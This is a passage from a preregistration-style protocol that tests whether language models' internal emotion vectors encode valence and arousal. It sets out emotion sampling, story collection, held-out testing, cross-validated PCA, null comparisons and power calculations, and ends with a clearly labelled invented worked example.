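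To test for circular order, the laboratory draws one held-out emotion from each eighth of the circle, counts the correct predictions in the plane of the two axes, and repeats this many times. Points on a straight line satisfy 232 predictions, so the threshold has to be higher. A higher threshold is reachable even if valence has twice the variance of arousal, since a perfect ellipse of that shape satisfies 266. Averaging the emotions in each eighth first would make the test too easy to pass, because the eight averages form an ellipse whenever both axes predict their ratings.

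The first three hypotheses count as supported if they reach the threshold and pass a permutation test after Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of the three p-values to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05. The last hypothesis, that there are no further dimensions, is a claim of absence, so it counts as supported only if its whole 95% interval lies on the right side of the threshold. Any hypothesis counts as contradicted if its whole 95% interval lies on the wrong side. Any other result is undecided. Gemma's PC3 holds 11.6% of the variance with very little noise from the stories, so the last hypothesis will probably fail there.

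### Drawing the emotions

Hollowell points out that the 45 words with 1977 ratings are a selected set, so his p-values don't extend to other emotions. Results from a random sample of a defined list would extend to the rest of that list. The NRC-VAD lexicon is large enough for this. A panel first marks the words that can complete "she feels ...", then sorts them into groups of synonyms, and the laboratory keeps one word per group.

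The design then divides the valence–arousal plane into eight sectors, splits each sector into an inner and an outer zone, and draws 16 words at random from each of the 16 zones, for a total of 256 emotions. It includes the inner zones because a list of only extreme words would form a ring by construction. The test of circular order uses the outer words, since a word near the centre has no clear direction. Sampling equally from the sectors also corrects the Anthropic list's tilt towards unpleasant words. Hollowell found that human ratings alone would put 101 of its 161 rated words on the unpleasant side of the axis.

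English may not have 256 feeling words that aren't synonyms, especially for calm feelings. If the list runs short, the laboratory should accept a smaller sample instead of adding near-duplicates.

Words land in an outer zone partly because of errors in their ratings, so a new panel should rate all 256 words, and only the new ratings should count in the test. The choice of ratings and words can change the test's result. When Hollowell fitted components to the rated words alone, arousal fell on PC2 in none of his six models with the 45 words from 1977, in five with the 161 words in NRC-VAD, and in two with the 126 words in the Warriner norms.

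### Collecting the texts

Four language models from different developers each write two stories for every combination of emotion and topic, with 80 topics. That makes 640 stories per emotion and 163,840 in total, about four-fifths the size of the Anthropic collection. Several models are needed as writers because, in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, changing which model wrote the stories roughly doubled the best arousal correlation in both models that read them. Two people should independently check a sample of stories so that their agreement can be measured, which Hollowell could not do because he checked his 300 alone.

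Human texts for every emotion would be expensive, so people write texts for only 48 of the held-out emotions, six per sector, with 40 texts per emotion. The test also includes scenes that convey the same 48 emotions without emotion words, each paired with a matched neutral version, as in Keeman's *AIPsy-Affect*. *AIPsy-Affect* uses six topics because, with three or fewer, a response to a topic is hard to distinguish from a response to an emotion.

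Such scenes can separate valence from the tone of individual words. In Keeman's set, the word-list tool VADER gave the wrong sign for six of the eight emotions. Scenes of amazement and admiration typically scored negative, while scenes of rage and grief scored slightly positive. A valence axis that ranks these scenes correctly must reflect something other than the sentiment of their individual words.

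### Choices to fix before extraction

The laboratory registers one rule for each step that earlier studies have handled differently.

- Pooling: average the activations over the second half of each text's tokens. This works for both long stories and short scenes, whereas starting at the 50th token would discard most of a short scene.
- Layer: choose the layer at which the two axes best predict ratings in five-fold cross-validation on the training emotions, then keep it. A fixed depth of two-thirds would have missed valence in Gemma 4 E4B.
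- Cleaning: clean the vectors as the Anthropic team did, and report the results without this step as a secondary analysis.
- Valence axis: use PC1 of the training emotions, because the hypothesis is that valence is the main way in which emotions differ.
- Arousal axis: use the mix of PC2 to PC5 that best predicts arousal ratings for the training emotions.

The arousal rule differs because PC2 is unstable. With 128 training emotions and Gemma's variance shares, sampling error would typically tilt PC2 about 36 degrees towards PC3. The laboratory should still report PC2's own correlation, which is relevant to whether arousal is the second most important difference.

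### The analysis, step by step

1. Split the 256 emotions at random into 128 for training and 128 for testing, with equal numbers from each zone. Split the topics into two sets of 40 and the writers into two pairs, A and B, and C and D.
2. Build the training vectors from stories by A and B on the first set of topics, which gives 160 stories per emotion.
3. Choose the layer, find the axes and fix their signs. Deposit the axes with a date, after which nobody may change them.
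4. Build two vectors for each test emotion from the second set of topics, one from C's stories and one from D's.
5. Score both vectors on the frozen axes, average the two scores, and compare the averages with the new ratings.
6. Score the human texts and the scenes without emotion words on the same axes.

The test emotions are therefore new in wording, topic and writer, so success would be convincing, but failure would be hard to explain. The remaining stories can help identify the cause. If the axes predict new emotions in stories by writers A and B but not in stories by C and D, the change of writers caused the failure.

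### Counting only variance that repeats

In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer and colleagues introduced cross-validated PCA, which separates real differences from noise. They showed mice about 2,800 images twice while recording about 10,000 neurons. They computed the principal components from one showing, projected the responses from both showings onto them, and measured the covariance between the two sets of scores. The response to an image repeats across showings and adds to the covariance, while noise differs between showings and contributes about zero on average.

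In an emotion map, stories by two writers can take the place of the two showings. With $x_i^C$ and $x_i^D$ as the centred vectors for test emotion i, and $u_k$ as a direction found from the training emotions, the repeatable variance along that direction is

$$\hat{s}_k = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i^C\cdot u_k)(x_i^D\cdot u_k)$$

The share used in the last hypothesis is this quantity divided by its total over all directions. The directions other than the two frozen axes come from a PCA on the training vectors after those axes are removed.

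The method is biased because noise can tilt its components away from the directions of greatest real variance, as Pospisil and Pillow (2024) showed in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*. With a different estimator, they found that the variance of later components in the mouse data falls off about 20% more steeply than Stringer and colleagues had concluded. In an emotion map, a tilt would move some real valence or arousal variance into later components and make two dimensions look less adequate than they are. The laboratory can measure this effect by simulating vectors with exactly two real dimensions and the observed noise.

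A share is also a better measure than a count of stable dimensions, because the count can grow with the number of stimuli. According to *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, the dimension measured in the mouse data was about 30 with 32 images and about 1,000 with 2,800. A longer list of emotions would probably also reveal more repeatable distinctions, many of them tiny.

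### Reliability as a ceiling

The two sets of scores also show how high a correlation with the ratings could be. If the scores from C's and D's stories correlate at r, the reliability of their average is

$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

and noise alone limits the expected correlation with ratings of reliability $R_{\text{ratings}}$ to about $\sqrt{R \cdot R_{\text{ratings}}}$. Suppose that arousal scores have a reliability of 0.5 and the ratings 0.9. The ceiling is then 0.67, so an observed correlation of 0.6 would be nearly as good as possible. If both reliabilities were 0.95, the same 0.6 would mean that the axis largely represents something else.

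C and D may write about emotions differently, so this reliability reflects differences between writers as well as noise. Comparing two halves of a single writer's stories measures the noise alone.

### What each null distribution rules out

No single comparison covers every rival explanation, so the protocol has five.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the emotion labels among stories with the same topic and writer, then rebuild all vectors | noise in the stories, or differences between topics, produces the dominant components |
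| Shuffle the ratings among the test emotions | the scores match the ratings by chance |
| Repeat the analysis on 256 concepts that aren't emotions | any varied set of concepts gives the same axes |
| Repeat the analysis on fixed word vectors | the vocabulary of the stories is enough |
| Take the maximum over layers, in the real and the shuffled data | the result comes from reporting the best layer |

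The laboratory must shuffle the labels before averaging the stories, because shuffling them afterward only renames the vectors and leaves the components unchanged. The last comparison is needed only if the laboratory also reports the best layer for the test emotions, since the training emotions determine the layer used for the main result.

Few studies of emotion vectors have made the third comparison. For each emotion word, the laboratory picks a job, place, object or type of weather with similar NRC-VAD ratings for valence and arousal. The same models then write stories about it on the same topics. If PC1 of these concepts matches valence as well as PC1 of the emotions does, the model has a general axis from bad to good. That axis would be real, but it wouldn't be evidence of anything specific to emotion.

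Some of the 256 concepts should be situations, such as having no options left or a clear path to a goal, to test Peiris's suggestion that emotion vectors reflect situations. Stories about a delivery robot with no route left, or a company with no buyers, can describe a lack of options without including a character who feels anything. If the "desperate" vector activates as strongly on these stories as on stories about a desperate person, that would support Peiris's reading.

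The fixed word vectors matter because vocabulary can make even predictions on held-out emotions succeed. Hollowell fitted a rotation between the emotion vectors of two models on four-fifths of the emotions and used it to predict the rest. Across fifteen pairs of models, the rotation placed all but one held-out emotion nearest its own vector in the second model. But when he built the two sets of vectors from different topics, simple word counts matched 88% of the emotions with no fitted rotation. Rotations fitted to the models' fixed word vectors also recovered every held-out emotion.

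The protocol should therefore report how much the correlation rises from the fixed vectors to the chosen layer, with an interval from resampling the test emotions. Because both correlations use the same emotions, much of the sampling error cancels in the difference. In Hollowell's comparison of arousal correlations between model sizes, accounting for this gave standard errors about a quarter as large as those from the usual formula.

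### How many emotions the test needs

The number of held-out emotions needed to detect a correlation r follows from Fisher's transformation:

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{\alpha}+z_{\text{power}}}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. Detecting r = 0.5 then requires (2.80/0.549)² + 3, or about 29, emotions. Holm's correction for three tests raises the first z value to 2.39 in the strictest case, and controlling for valence and its square requires two more emotions.

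| True correlation | One test at 5% | Three tests, corrected | Three tests, with valence and its square removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 47 | 62 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 113 | 115 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 258 | 260 |

Noise in the scores increases the number of emotions needed. With a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.3 appears as 0.285, and the last column rises from 115 to 128, so the protocol holds out 128 emotions. With 80, the test could reliably detect only arousal correlations of about 0.38 or more. With the 45 words from 1977, the correlation would have to be nearly 0.5, even if the scores were perfectly reliable and the axes were found from other words.

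The 48 emotions with human texts give 80% power to detect a correlation of about 0.4 in a single test at the 5% level. That is enough to confirm valence at the strength seen so far, but the test could miss a weak arousal axis.

Adding stories helps much less once the averages are precise. Noise makes up at most about 1.3% of Gemma's "afraid" vector, which averages 1,200 stories, and that limit would rise to only about 9% with 160. Adding texts helps more when a collection has only a few per emotion. Keeman calculated that his first set, with 96 emotional scenes, had 80% power only for differences in cosine similarity of 0.009 or more, while the observed differences were between 0.001 and 0.005. If the detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the number of scenes, it is still about 0.006 for the 192 in *AIPsy-Affect*.

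### An invented data set, from scores to verdict

The following invented numbers describe eight test emotions, one per sector, in a model whose activations have only three dimensions. Each pair has one score from C's stories and one from D's. Axis 1 is the frozen PC1, axis 2 is the frozen arousal axis, and axis 3 is the remaining direction.

| Emotion | Rated valence, arousal | Axis 1 (C, D) | Axis 2 (C, D) | Axis 3 (C, D) |
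|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 4, 0 | 5, 3 | 3, 1 | 3, −1 |
| excited | 3, 3 | 2, 4 | 0, 2 | −2, 3 |
| astonished | 0, 4 | −1, −3 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 |
| afraid | −3, 3 | −6, −4 | 5, 3 | −3, 0 |
| miserable | −4, 0 | −1, −3 | −1, −3 | −1, −3 |
| gloomy | −3, −3 | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | 3, 1 |
| sleepy | 0, −4 | 2, 0 | −3, −1 | −2, 0 |
| serene | 3, −3 | 1, 3 | −3, −5 | 0, −3 |

On axis 1, the averages of the two scores are 4, 3, −2, −5, −2, −1, 1 and 2. Their squares add up to 64, the squared valence ratings add up to 68, and the products of scores and ratings add up to 57. The correlation is 57/√(64 × 68) = 0.86, and p is about 0.006 if the scores are roughly normally distributed. The correlation is above 0.5 and p is below the corrected limit of 0.017, so the data support a valence axis. The scores from C and D correlate at 0.78, which gives their average a reliability of 0.88. With that much noise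 in the scores, even perfect ratings would be expected to correlate with them at no more than 0.94, so 0.86 is close to the maximum.

On axis 2, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.79 with arousal. Controlling for valence and its square doesn't change this, because the eight emotions are spread evenly over the plane. The correlation is far above the threshold of 0.3, but only four degrees of freedom remain and p is about 0.06, so the result for the arousal axis is undecided.

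Circular order predicts that happy and serene, which are neighbours on the rated circle, should be closer together than excited and gloomy, which are opposites. This prediction is wrong, because the squared distance on the first two axes is 40 for the neighbours and only 20 for the opposites. Of the 288 predictions, 196 are correct, 87 are wrong and 5 are ties. The number correct is well below 252, even though both axes match their ratings closely. With only one emotion per sector, there is nothing to resample to get an interval, so this test is also undecided.

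In C's stories alone, the squared scores on the three axes add up to 76, 58 and 40, so axis 3 accounts for 23% of the ordinary variance. Cross-validation instead uses the products of C's and D's scores, which add up to 56, 42 and 3, so axis 3 accounts for 3% of the repeatable variance. That is below the 5% limit, but with only eight emotions, the true share could be as high as about 23%, so it is also undecided whether there are further dimensions.

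A sample of this size should produce one clear result out of four. With 128 emotions, an arousal correlation of 0.79 would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

### Possible outcomes

| Outcome on held-out emotions | View it supports |
|---|---|
| Both axes predict ratings, including for human texts and scenes without emotion words, and clearly better than fixed word vectors do | models organise emotions by valence and arousal |
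| Both axes pass, and the non-emotion concepts give equally good ones | valence and arousal are general axes of meaning |
| Valence passes and arousal is contradicted | pleasantness is the only one of the two axes that generalises |
| Fixed word vectors predict the ratings as well as the chosen layer does | the structure comes from the words |
| The axes pass for stories by language models and are contradicted for human texts | the structure comes from how models write about emotion |
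| The axes fit the training emotions, and both are contradicted on the test emotions | the axes are small-sample artifacts |
| Both axes pass and circular order is contradicted | the plane is real, but the emotions don't form a ring in it |
| Both axes pass and another component holds more than 5% of the repeatable variance | the axes are real, but two dimensions don't suffice |

Several rows can apply at once. For example, an arousal axis might beat the fixed word vectors while a valence axis doesn't, in which case the two axes would have different origins.

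### A version for studies with few conditions

A laboratory that can run only a handful of conditions can use an existing axis, and shouldn't look for new ones in so little data. Hollowell released emotion vectors for all six Gemma 2 models, so a small study of one of those models can take the valence axis from 171 emotions and ask a single question about it.

A study like Usman's could test whether unpleasant messages move the model towards the unpleasant end of that axis. His messages did not separate tone from request, so the new design would combine two tones (pleasant and unpleasant) with two requests (explain the problem and deliver working code), using 16 differently worded messages for each combination. The laboratory would register the predicted direction, average the activations over tasks for each of the 64 messages, and compare the 32 pleasant messages with the 32 unpleasant ones.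 This comparison would have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.7 standard deviations.

If a study can't add conditions, eight is the practical minimum for a permutation test of pleasant against unpleasant. With four of each, there are 70 ways to assign the labels, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. With three of each, there are 20 ways, and the lowest p-value is 0.1. A study with only six conditions can still publish its map, with the components numbered rather than named.
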